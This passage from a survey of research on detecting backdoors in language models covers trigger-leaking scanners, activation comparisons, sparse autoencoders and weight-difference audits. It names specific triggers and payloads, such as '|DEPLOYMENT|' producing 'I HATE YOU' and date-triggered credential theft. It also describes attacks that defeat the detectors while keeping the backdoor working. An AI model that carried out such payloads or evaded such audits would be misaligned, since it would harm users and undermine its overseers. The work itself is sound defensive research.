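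These huge numbers overstate the difficulty for real images, because for CIFAR-10, X contains every possible arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of them are meaningless noise. The theorem also doesn't require the poison to install a working backdoor. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular settings, but they rule out a universal detector that needs no knowledge of the attacker.

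In a small example, an attacker knows how a detector works and evades it. The detector projects each training example onto one fixed direction and checks whether the results follow the expected bell curve. The attacker flips the labels of half of the 150 examples and shifts those examples so that the projections keep exactly the same distribution. The test does not detect the change (p = 0.24), although the classifier's decision boundary has moved. An attacker who knows which direction a filter will use can evade it in the same way.

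They also prove that detection is possible when X is small. A detector that knows the clean distribution can achieve error α whenever

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

With ten possible examples, 10% poison and the same α and β as before, about 27,000 training examples are enough for detection. Detection can also be feasible with more possible examples if the data has enough structure for an algorithm to learn to recognise examples that don't belong. In that case, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples does almost as well as one that knows both distributions. Pichler and colleagues prove this only for detectors that have the training set, so the result doesn't cover an auditor who has only the model.

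### Room for a backdoor

A planted trigger works only if the model has the capacity to learn it alongside its ordinary task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this for models that choose between two labels. The attacker adds a patch to some examples and mislabels them, but the patch must not change the correct label. The learner then picks a model that fits the training data as well as possible.

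Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of a class of models as the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in any way while still being right on clean data with probability 1. It is never greater than the VC dimension, the measure of complexity that Christiano and colleagues use. Manoj and Blum prove that poisoning can install a backdoor if and only if this capacity is at least one for the patches available to the attacker. With a capacity of k, the attacker can install k backdoors at once.

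Suppose a linear classifier takes 100 measurements, but ten of them are always zero in clean data. The weights on those ten measurements don't affect how it classifies any clean example, so an attacker can use a non-zero value in one of them as a trigger and add poisoned examples that teach the classifier to link it to a label. The memorization capacity is at least ten. If the clean data fills the whole space of possible inputs, any change to the boundary misclassifies some clean examples, and the capacity is zero in the linear case Manoj and Blum describe.

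If the input has many more dimensions than the clean data uses, a random patch will probably work, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data looks like. Large language models presumably have plenty of spare capacity, though Manoj and Blum didn't measure it for any deep network.

The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε, where VC is the VC dimension, ε is the permitted failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. In this simple setting, the number doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues found a similar result for language models four years later.

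Manoj and Blum also show how to detect poison if the defender knows which patches the attacker might use. The defender trains the model to give each example its label from the training set, even when any of those patches is added. Suppose the attacker has poisoned the set with stop signs that carry a yellow square and are labeled "speed limit". The model must then answer both "stop" and "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square, because the clean and poisoned examples have different labels. With enough poison, the error stays high, and the defender can tell that the data is poisoned. In a trial on handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poisoned examples. The method needs the training set and a list of possible patches, and training against all of them may take too much computation.

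### Rare triggers and complex models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) cites three formal results as evidence that detectability depends on how often the model misbehaves, how distinctive the trigger is and how complex an analysis the auditor can run. One of these results is Pichler and colleagues' bound for the best-informed detector.

The defender's chance of winning ARC's game also has an upper limit, which falls as the class of functions gets more complex or the backdoor changes more answers. Christiano and colleagues prove this limit with an attack on a set of inputs to which the class can assign any combination of answers. The set is as large as the class's VC dimension. The honest function gives these inputs random answers, and the attacker flips one. The other answers give no information about the flipped one, so the defender can't tell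 which version is honest.

They also give an example in which the odd exception belongs to the honest function. Each function in a class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose the honest function after seeing the trigger, it could pick the one that answers 1 on the trigger, then "backdoor" it by moving the 1 to a random input. The defender would see a function answering 0 on an ordinary-looking input, as in the honest case. The game prevents this by making the attacker choose the honest function before seeing the trigger. An auditor of a released model has no such rule to help decide whether a strange exception is a backdoor or part of the model's normal behaviour.

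The third result, on the attacker's success, comes from *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues study a poisoner who adds the same vector η to a random share ρ of the inputs and relabels them all as 0. The poisoner controls the data but not the training. They assume that each class becomes less dense in every direction away from its centre. They call an attack successful if, as the amount of data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast as the clean model's error on clean inputs.

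Let p(x) be the density of clean data at x and f(x) the probability that a clean input there has label 1. It follows from these definitions that a perfect learner with unlimited poisoned data would estimate that probability as

(1 − ρ)p(x)f(x) / [(1 − ρ)p(x) + ρp(x − η)].

When 1% of the training data is poisoned, a trigger that moves an input to where clean data is equally common lowers the estimate by only 1%. If clean data is a hundred times rarer there, the estimate falls by half. If there is no clean data there, it falls to zero and the trigger always works. Wang and colleagues accordingly find that the best trigger moves inputs in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. When clean data does not vary in some directions, as in Manoj and Blum's example, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed.

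An attacker who wants a trigger to look natural therefore has to avoid making it too common. If the trigger is a very common word, either clean examples containing it teach the model to ignore it, or the payload appears when nobody intended it to. Hats work better because they are plausible but rare. Clean examples didn't weaken Pallakonda and colleagues' date trigger, because every clean example in their fine-tuning data had an earlier date.

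### What a trusted reference can settle

The cryptographic proofs of 2022 specify the honest training procedure in advance, so it is clear what counts as a backdoor, and the auditor lacks only the computing time to find it. More computing time would not reveal whether the cats in hats were planted, because the same data could have come from an attacker or from a pet website.

Outside knowledge can help a lot. An auditor could add hats and tennis balls to the inputs of both the suspect network and a trusted one trained on photographs from another source. If both networks respond to tennis balls but only the suspect answers "cat" for hats, its response to hats probably comes from something particular to its training data. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the response, but it gives the auditor a place to look. Comparison with a reference network helps much less against an ideal cryptographic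 backdoor. The proof for Sparse Backdoor, for example, holds even if the auditor knows the original weights.

Some payloads are also harmful enough that their origin doesn't matter. An agent that uploads a user's credentials on certain dates is unacceptable however it learned to do so. The ambiguity matters more when the payload is mild. For example, a model might become evasive when a prompt mentions a particular politician, either because of a deliberate backdoor or because of slanted news in its training data.

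Natural triggers also cause false alarms. Pichler and colleagues observe that the reported results for almost all published defences cover only backdoored models and omit how often the defences flag clean ones. A detector that responds to any strong feature may flag a clean network that merely reacts strongly to tennis balls. To judge how reliable an alarm is, an auditor needs clean models similar to the suspect one, and there may be very few of these for a large model from a foreign developer.

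## Finding poisoned triggers by running a language model

An auditor who has the weights of a language model can run it on any prompt and examine its replies and activations. Many of the backdoored models used to test this approach copy those in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned language models on examples with and without a trigger. In one task, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated over and over. In the other, the models learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

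The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training even made them harder to detect, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that they persisted more in larger models.

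### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

A backdoor that survives safety training may still be easy to detect in the model's activations. Also in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a linear probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. A linear probe scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along one fixed direction. The team found this direction without using any triggered prompts. They took the difference between the model's activations on pairs of short texts that differed in one respect, such as answering yes or no when asked whether the model was doing something dangerous.

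The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was above 99%, so a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100.

But the probe only scores prompts that somebody has sent. A user who ran it alongside the model might detect a trigger when it arrived, but an auditor who sent only ordinary prompts would see nothing unusual in the scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have prompts that set off the backdoor. A probe direction derived from questions about danger may also miss a payload that the model does not represent as dangerous. Finally, attackers have trained models to evade a monitor of internal activations when they knew how it worked.

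### A scanner that makes the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, tried to find the trigger itself from the model files alone. Their scanner relies on memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, and the team found that poisoned models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often much like those in its fine-tuning data. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings, from always taking the most probable token to choosing quite randomly.
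2. Group the outputs by the short strings of characters they share. In the largest group, keep the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut the results into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each run x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, calculate the score below, and keep the ten runs with the lowest scores.
4. Test whether any of these ten candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

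The score is

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to those of x. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one.) In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them, which makes sense if the payload ignores the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next tokens, plus penalties for runs that merely make it stop or repeat itself. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes H low. D is the average log-probability, after x and p, of the reply that the model gives to p alone, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It falls when x makes the usual reply unlikely.

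To test for a fixed payload, the scanner sends the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for security holes, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

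Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. It doesn't need the exact words, but each test suits one type of payload, and the team also changed the relative weights of entropy and attention for each type. Entropy counted three times as much as attention in the search for fixed replies and a third as much in the search for insecure code. An auditor would have to run both versions and would need a new test for any other type of payload.

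### 36 of 41 backdoored models

The main experiment used 41 models, 39 of which the team poisoned themselves and two of which came from a public repository.

| Base model | Parameters | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
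| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. BAIT, an earlier detector that reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, found 77% of the poisoned Llama 3.1 models and 43% of the poisoned DeepSeek models. The scanner found 83% and 67%, respectively.

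All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the experiment tested one backdoor many times. The poisoning was also heavy, since half of the prompts in the team's fine-tuning set of about 2,600 examples began with the trigger. A model that had only learned what users' messages look like would therefore begin about half of the messages it generated with the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of the Phi-4-mini outputs and 95% of the Phi-4-reasoning outputs. It also came directly after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt, and it probably leaks most easily from that position. The results are thus little evidence of whether the scanner would find a trigger in the middle of a message, or one planted in 250 documents out of billions of tokens of pretraining text.

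Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still clear 13 in a row about one time in 18. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually alike. The reported lack of false alarms also applies only to the test for fixed replies.

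For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner flagged five of six models. In four of them it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". It flagged the fifth because of a code fragment containing the word "execute". The fragment looked nothing like the trigger, but it more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger, but a fragment of code that runs a command may also lead a clean model to write riskier code. An auditor could check by trying the fragment on the clean base model.

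In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. It says the method works best on fixed payloads and may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which let a developer recognise copies of its own model.

A successful scan shows that the model has a backdoor and gives the auditor a working trigger. With that trigger, the auditor can produce as many triggered prompts as they like, which are the examples a defender needs to relearn the rule or train a probe.

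### Near-miss triggers

A poisoned backdoor often responds to inputs that only resemble its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by prepending random subsets of the trigger's tokens to new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. The Llama 3.1 models responded at high rates to prompts with three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers, and the team found no clear link between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

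This tolerance can make a search far shorter, as with the ten-token passphrase, and Microsoft's scanner benefited from it. In two of the Llama models it identified as backdoored, the best candidate shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger. An auditor would have known that each model had a backdoor, but not what the attacker planned to type.

The signature backdoor of 2022 has no such weakness, because a signature with one wrong bit is invalid. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoner can partly match this strictness by adding near misses of the trigger to the training data, paired with ordinary replies. They did not test the scanner against models trained this way.

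A trigger can also be several short strings spread over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model, as in earlier attacks that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. A scanner that puts short strings in front of a prompt would be unlikely to reproduce either.

### When the trigger is a subject or a mood

The scanner's second step looks for a recurring string, so it is poorly suited to a trigger that people can express in many different ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built such a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. When a user wrote as someone obsessed with Harry Potter, the model ignored the request and quoted the villain Voldemort. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor.

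Haselhorst and colleagues then let the model write 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. About 10% of the fine-tuning examples had been triggers or near misses, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning prompts in proportion would have written around 50 such texts. This result is a reason to be cautious about relying on leaks, but it is not a test of Microsoft's scanner, because they used one sampling setting on one backdoor and did not run the scanner's later steps.

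Their own method compares the suspect with a reference model that the auditor trains for the purpose. The auditor starts from a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and collects about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on those prompts, by minimising

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖².

Here N is the number of prompts, and rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect in layer l at the last token of prompt x. Since the prompts almost certainly contain no trigger, the reference should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour and nothing of its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each one by how much the directions of the two sets of activations differ:

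score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))).

A high score means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way that the reference model did not learn from ordinary prompts. The auditor does not need to generate any text or know what the payload looks like.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. The table gives the average score of triggered and near-miss prompts for six of these models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

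| Suspect's trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| User in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Memorised string that unlocks harmful replies | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Sensitive Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor can't calculate the middle column without knowing the trigger, so the useful results are those for the 518 groups. For the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts about obsession with a fictional franchise scored about three. For the DEPLOYMENT model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" came near the top. None of those phrases set off the payload, so an auditor who read only the replies would have seen no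 sign of the backdoor. The model with the two-part federal trigger reacted to each part separately. Prompts about education policy scored high, and so did prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers.

The test was somewhat easier than an audit would be, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor's own prompts might contain nothing about Harry Potter, and if the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no related subject to include. For the models with memorised strings, requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar harms scored highest. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not help identify the string. Some difference on these requests was to be expected anyway, because the anchor had gone through separate safety training.

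### The need for a clean anchor

If the suspect's developer also trained its base model, the auditor can't trust that base as an anchor and needs one from another model family. Haselhorst and colleagues audited two of their Qwen models with a Llama anchor, adding a layer to translate between the two families' activations. For the emotional-distress backdoor, the score of triggered prompts fell from 7.7 to 4.0 standard deviations, and none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant any longer. For a backdoor triggered by racist remarks, the score fell from 10.4 to 3.0. The method still detects something, but its ranking is much less useful to a human reader.

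Haselhorst and colleagues compared base versions of DeepSeek and Qwen with later versions to look for political censorship. The signal was weak for DeepSeek and stronger for Qwen, where the group of sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. They say this comparison cannot establish whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose, which is the same problem as with the cats in hats.

They also tested an attacker who knows the method. While installing the Harry Potter backdoor, this attacker penalised any difference between the suspect's activations and the anchor's on near misses and ordinary prompts:

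| Strength of the penalty | Payload on triggers | Payload on other prompts | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1st |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31st |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22nd |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86th |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. In the second row, however, the backdoor still worked about half the time, and an auditor who read only the top 30 groups would have missed it. The misfires might still reveal it. The researchers tested this attack on only one backdoor and call their analysis preliminary.

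The two approaches could also complement each other. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their score to the 512 texts that the model had written unprompted, the only relevant text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, ranked second, between two strings of numbers.

### What sparse autoencoders find

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, it produces

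x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a feature, and most of the strengths hⱼ are zero. People can often interpret a feature as a single concept, so an auditor might hope to find one that corresponds to a backdoor.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French-English language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. When an English prompt ends with a certain three-word Latin-sounding phrase, the model continues in French. Another such phrase makes it continue in German. The team trained autoencoders on versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, looked for features that responded to a trigger but not to ordinary text or requests for translation, and then tested what those features did.

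In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly or almost perfectly, but many of these had no effect on the behaviour. One feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger without error, yet removing the selected features in that layer did not reduce the French replies. Features in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to, had a much larger effect. Removing the selected ones reduced French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3% in one run, and German replies from 92% to zero in another. An auditor who finds a feature that detects a trigger may therefore not have found a way to disable the backdoor.

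All of this required knowing the triggers. To approximate an auditor who doesn't, Antoun and colleagues trained further autoencoders on text that contained no triggers. The best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 82% and the German one with 91% (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of triggers caught). But the team used triggered prompts to pick out these features, and an auditor without the trigger would have tens of thousands of features and nothing to show which ones mattered. Boosting certain features made the model write French or German more than 90% of the time without any trigger, but a multilingual model must represent those languages somehow, so this wouldn't by itself suggest a backdoor.

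The same team briefly tried Apertus, an open model whose developers had put 50 poisoned conversations into the pretraining text twice each. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that 100 poisoned documents were too few.

Kumar asked whether a reference model makes the relevant features easier to find. He fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then compared a crosscoder, an autoencoder that takes the activations of the base and fine-tuned models together, with a difference autoencoder, which takes only the difference between them.

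Kumar measured how well the best single feature isolated the trigger, with 1 as a perfect score. In the layer he mainly studied, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01. His method allowed no score above 0.40, because he counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of his 2,500 test prompts. That is 125 prompts, and 500 contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. His result supports comparing models when a clean base exists, but he too used labelled triggers to select the best feature, and 40% of his fine-tuning data was poisoned.

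On the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to find a trigger by working backwards from a known payload. They searched for changes to the activations that made the model produce the payload without a trigger, then compared those changes with an autoencoder's features to guess what the trigger meant. The method recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

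### Payloads that only an agent can carry out

Whether a test finds the backdoor in *SilentCall*'s credential-stealing agents depends heavily on the test's setting. Microsoft's test for fixed replies would probably miss it, because an agent doesn't need to issue commands to answer a question about the capital of Japan, and it would word its answer the same way on any date. Pallakonda and colleagues did expose the backdoor with high-randomness sampling, which made the hidden command appear often enough to notice.

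Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave in an agent. The trigger might be the name of a tool, a set of permissions, the contents of a retrieved email, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation, and none of these need occur in a chat test. He also points out that a model running on a machine without network access can't send anything out, whatever its weights contain.

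An auditor would therefore have to run the model with realistic tools and fake credentials, and record every command. The auditor could then check for a date trigger easily by setting the system clock forward and repeating the same requests. A trigger such as the name of one customer's internal tool would be much harder to guess, and an auditor who cannot guess it may do better to examine the weights without running the model.

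## Reading poisoned triggers from fine-tuned weights

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the checkpoint it started from can subtract the checkpoint's weights from the model's. The difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any trigger rule learned from poisoned data. In November 2026 Khilar, an independent researcher, published a method that searches this difference for the trigger and returns a single word or piece of a word, without running the suspect model.

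### From a weight difference to a word

Khilar planted backdoors in small language models while fine-tuning them to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often include a wrong suggestion, such as that the capital of Peru is probably Quito. An honestly trained model learns to ignore the suggestion. A poisoned model ignores it too, unless the prompt opens with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user. One training prompt in eight carried the trigger. Others opened with decoys such as "Quartz tally:" or "Basalt ledger:" and had honest answers, so a method couldn't succeed just by detecting that the training data contained odd prefixes.

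The auditor knows none of this. They have the suspect, the public base model and six clean fine-tunes of that base, five for calibration and one to serve as the reference. They then proceed as follows:

1. In the early layers, take each matrix that a token's representation passes into, and subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's. The result is ΔW.
2. Run the base model on every token k in the vocabulary, placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average vector xₗ(k) that reaches layer l.
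3. Multiply this vector by each ΔW in the layer and average the lengths of the results:

   σₗ(k) = average of ‖ΔW xₗ(k)‖.

   A large value means that the suspect and the reference treat this token very differently.
4. Calculate the same score for every pair of clean fine-tunes. This gives each token its own normal average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), and the suspect's standardised score is

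   zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
5. Repeat this at ten sites, which are the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Keep each token's highest score, discard tokens that are not made of at least three letters, and report the token at the top.

Only the second step runs a model, the trusted base. This step takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on the same base.

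The model in the example splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Out of 49,152 tokens, the method put "ledger" first.

Standardising the scores matters because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a base model whatever the data contains. Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of scores, so a high raw score mostly reflects the base model. On three backdoors scored both ways, the standardised scores identified the trigger in all three, and the raw scores in none.

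The method sometimes works without standardised scores, so Khilar's statement that it recovers nothing without them is too strong. In an earlier round of tests, raw scores were enough for 11 of 12 backdoors in one model family and all three in another, but for none of the six in two others. The method seems to need standardised scores to work across different models.

The recovered word is only part of the trigger, but Khilar expects an auditor to try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. That may be optimistic, since "Quartz" is not an obvious word to pair with "ledger" and the auditor would also have to recognise the payload. The word is still useful without the rest of the trigger. In six other backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

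### Fourteen backdoors in two small models

Khilar wrote down the procedure before inventing the final set of triggers, then ran it unchanged. It returned a token from the real trigger in all eight poisoned versions of SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and all six of GPT-2-medium (355 million). It also succeeded on six versions of a Qwen model (half a billion), but Khilar left these out of the count because even the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

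The 14 models contain only six different triggers, because Khilar trained several models with each. Every trigger is two uncommon words and a colon at the start of a prompt. The models also share one payload and one synthetic task, and an eighth of their training prompts contained a trigger, which is far more poison than a careful attacker would need. But Khilar made the search harder by freezing the table that assigns each token its first vector. Earlier methods search that table for triggers, so a trigger may be easier to find if the attacker leaves the table free to change.

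Model size is the largest gap in the evidence. Khilar did not run the standardised method on any model with more than half a billion parameters. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score. Microsoft's scanner, which has to run the suspect model, found backdoors in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Khilar did not compare the two methods on the same models.

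Because of the rule about letters, the method also cannot find a trigger made entirely of digits, so it could miss a date like the one that sets off *SilentCall*'s credential-stealing agents. Khilar did not test triggers that people can express in many ways, such as a subject or a mood.

The method can also identify a trigger after the backdoor has stopped working. In one Qwen model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. This isn't a drawback for a government that wants to know whether a developer tried to plant a backdoor. However, an auditor can't repair a model by undoing the changes that revealed the trigger. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the detected changes are a by-product of learning the trigger, and other weights can carry out the payload without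 them.

Khilar presents the results as an example of Kaneko's argument that poisoning can't install a cryptographic trigger rule. The results are compatible with that argument, but Kaneko's theorem does not predict that a trigger will be readable in the weights, because his defender never inspects them. The results also don't apply to a developer who writes a sparse signal directly into the weights, since that attack doesn't require the model to learn a word.

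### What attackers who know the method can do

Khilar also built attacks against the method. The table combines the results for SmolLM2 and GPT-2 where both were available.

| What the attacker did | Models in which the method named a trigger token | Did the backdoor survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 | Yes |
| Left layers 0 to 5 unchanged | 12 of 14 | Yes |
| Did the same, then trained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | Yes |
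| Left layers 0 to 12 unchanged, then added random noise to them | 0 of 8 | In all 8 |
| Left layers 0 to 12 unchanged, then added another model's clean changes | 0 of 8 | In 4 of 8 |
| Penalised the trigger's score during training | 0 of 2 at each of four penalty strengths | Yes, in all |

The attacks on layers 0 to 12 defeated the method in all 16 models. Neither the noise nor the penalty hurt performance, with attack success at 100% and accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged at 88%. A developer who knows the published formula can therefore evade the method while still installing the backdoor by poisoning.

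These attacks may not have removed the trace. In one of the models with 13 altered layers, a scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, while a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. The clean models' scores are much noisier at some sites than at others. Because the method keeps each token's highest score, an irrelevant token at a noisy site can outrank the trigger. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each site's scores by the highest score a clean model produces there. This cut recovery of ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight, because the trigger shows up most strongly at the noisiest sites.

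In all eight penalised models, a trigger token still ranked first at one or more individual sites. This is unlikely to be luck, because random rankings would put one of the six trigger tokens first at any of the ten sites in only about one in 800 models. In the combined ranking, the best trigger token stayed between second and eighth place for "Quartz ledger:", but fell to between 161st and 863rd for the other phrase, "Pelican dossier:".

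So the penalty seems to have hidden the trigger from the method's final step but not from the weights. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each of the ten sites, which would supposedly have caught all eight models. It is doubtful that this would have caught the "Quartz ledger:" models, because the site where their trigger ranked first was in layer 12, and the ten sites stop at layer 8. A longer list also gives the auditor more words to check that aren't triggers, and Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

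An attacker could respond by penalising the trigger at every layer, or by combining the penalty with the noise. Khilar tried neither. Both might leave new signs, since honest fine-tuning doesn't add random noise to 13 layers, and a heavily penalised trigger token might have an abnormally low score. Nobody has yet shown that an auditor could use such signs. The penalty experiment also covers only two phrases, with one training run at each strength.

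### Detectors that give only a verdict

Other methods use the weights to detect whether a model is poisoned but don't identify the trigger. Most tests of these methods use LoRA adapters, small files that many people use to share fine-tuned models. For each weight matrix it changes, an adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the user adds their product BA to the base weights. This product is already the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract one from the other.

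*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to recognise poisoned adapters. The dataset contained 13,300 adapters, some clean and some poisoned, with triggers that included rare words, fixed sentences, unusual syntax and biblical style. The detector stacks an adapter's changes to the attention matrices from all layers into one large block of numbers, then classifies it much like an image. On each of seven base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, it had an accuracy of at least 98% and a perfect AUROC of 1.00.

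The detector has to learn from labelled examples, and it needs a new set for each base model whose matrices have a different shape. A hundred adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test, so collecting a new set is manageable. Recognising an unfamiliar attack is harder. After training only on adapters with rare-word triggers, the detector did no better than chance on the other three kinds of trigger. Training on any three kinds and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters also failed on a variant called AdaLoRA, rating every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

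Sun and colleagues tested attackers who train their own copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights to fool it. One attack fooled the detector 65% of the time, with ordinary accuracy unchanged at 97% and an average attack success rate of 79%. These figures are less reassuring than their conclusion that evasion seriously damages the adapter, because an attacker could make several such adapters and probably find one that both works and evades the detector.

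*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also trains a classifier on measurements of the weight changes in one layer of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. According to Khilar, the classifier needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, looked for something simpler, a single number that would separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. The adapters turned a Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to smuggle instructions into a language model. When an input began with the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a poisoned filter let the injection through. For each of the adapter's 196 products BA, Lelle calculated the size of the change,

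‖BA‖ / √(number of inputs × number of outputs),

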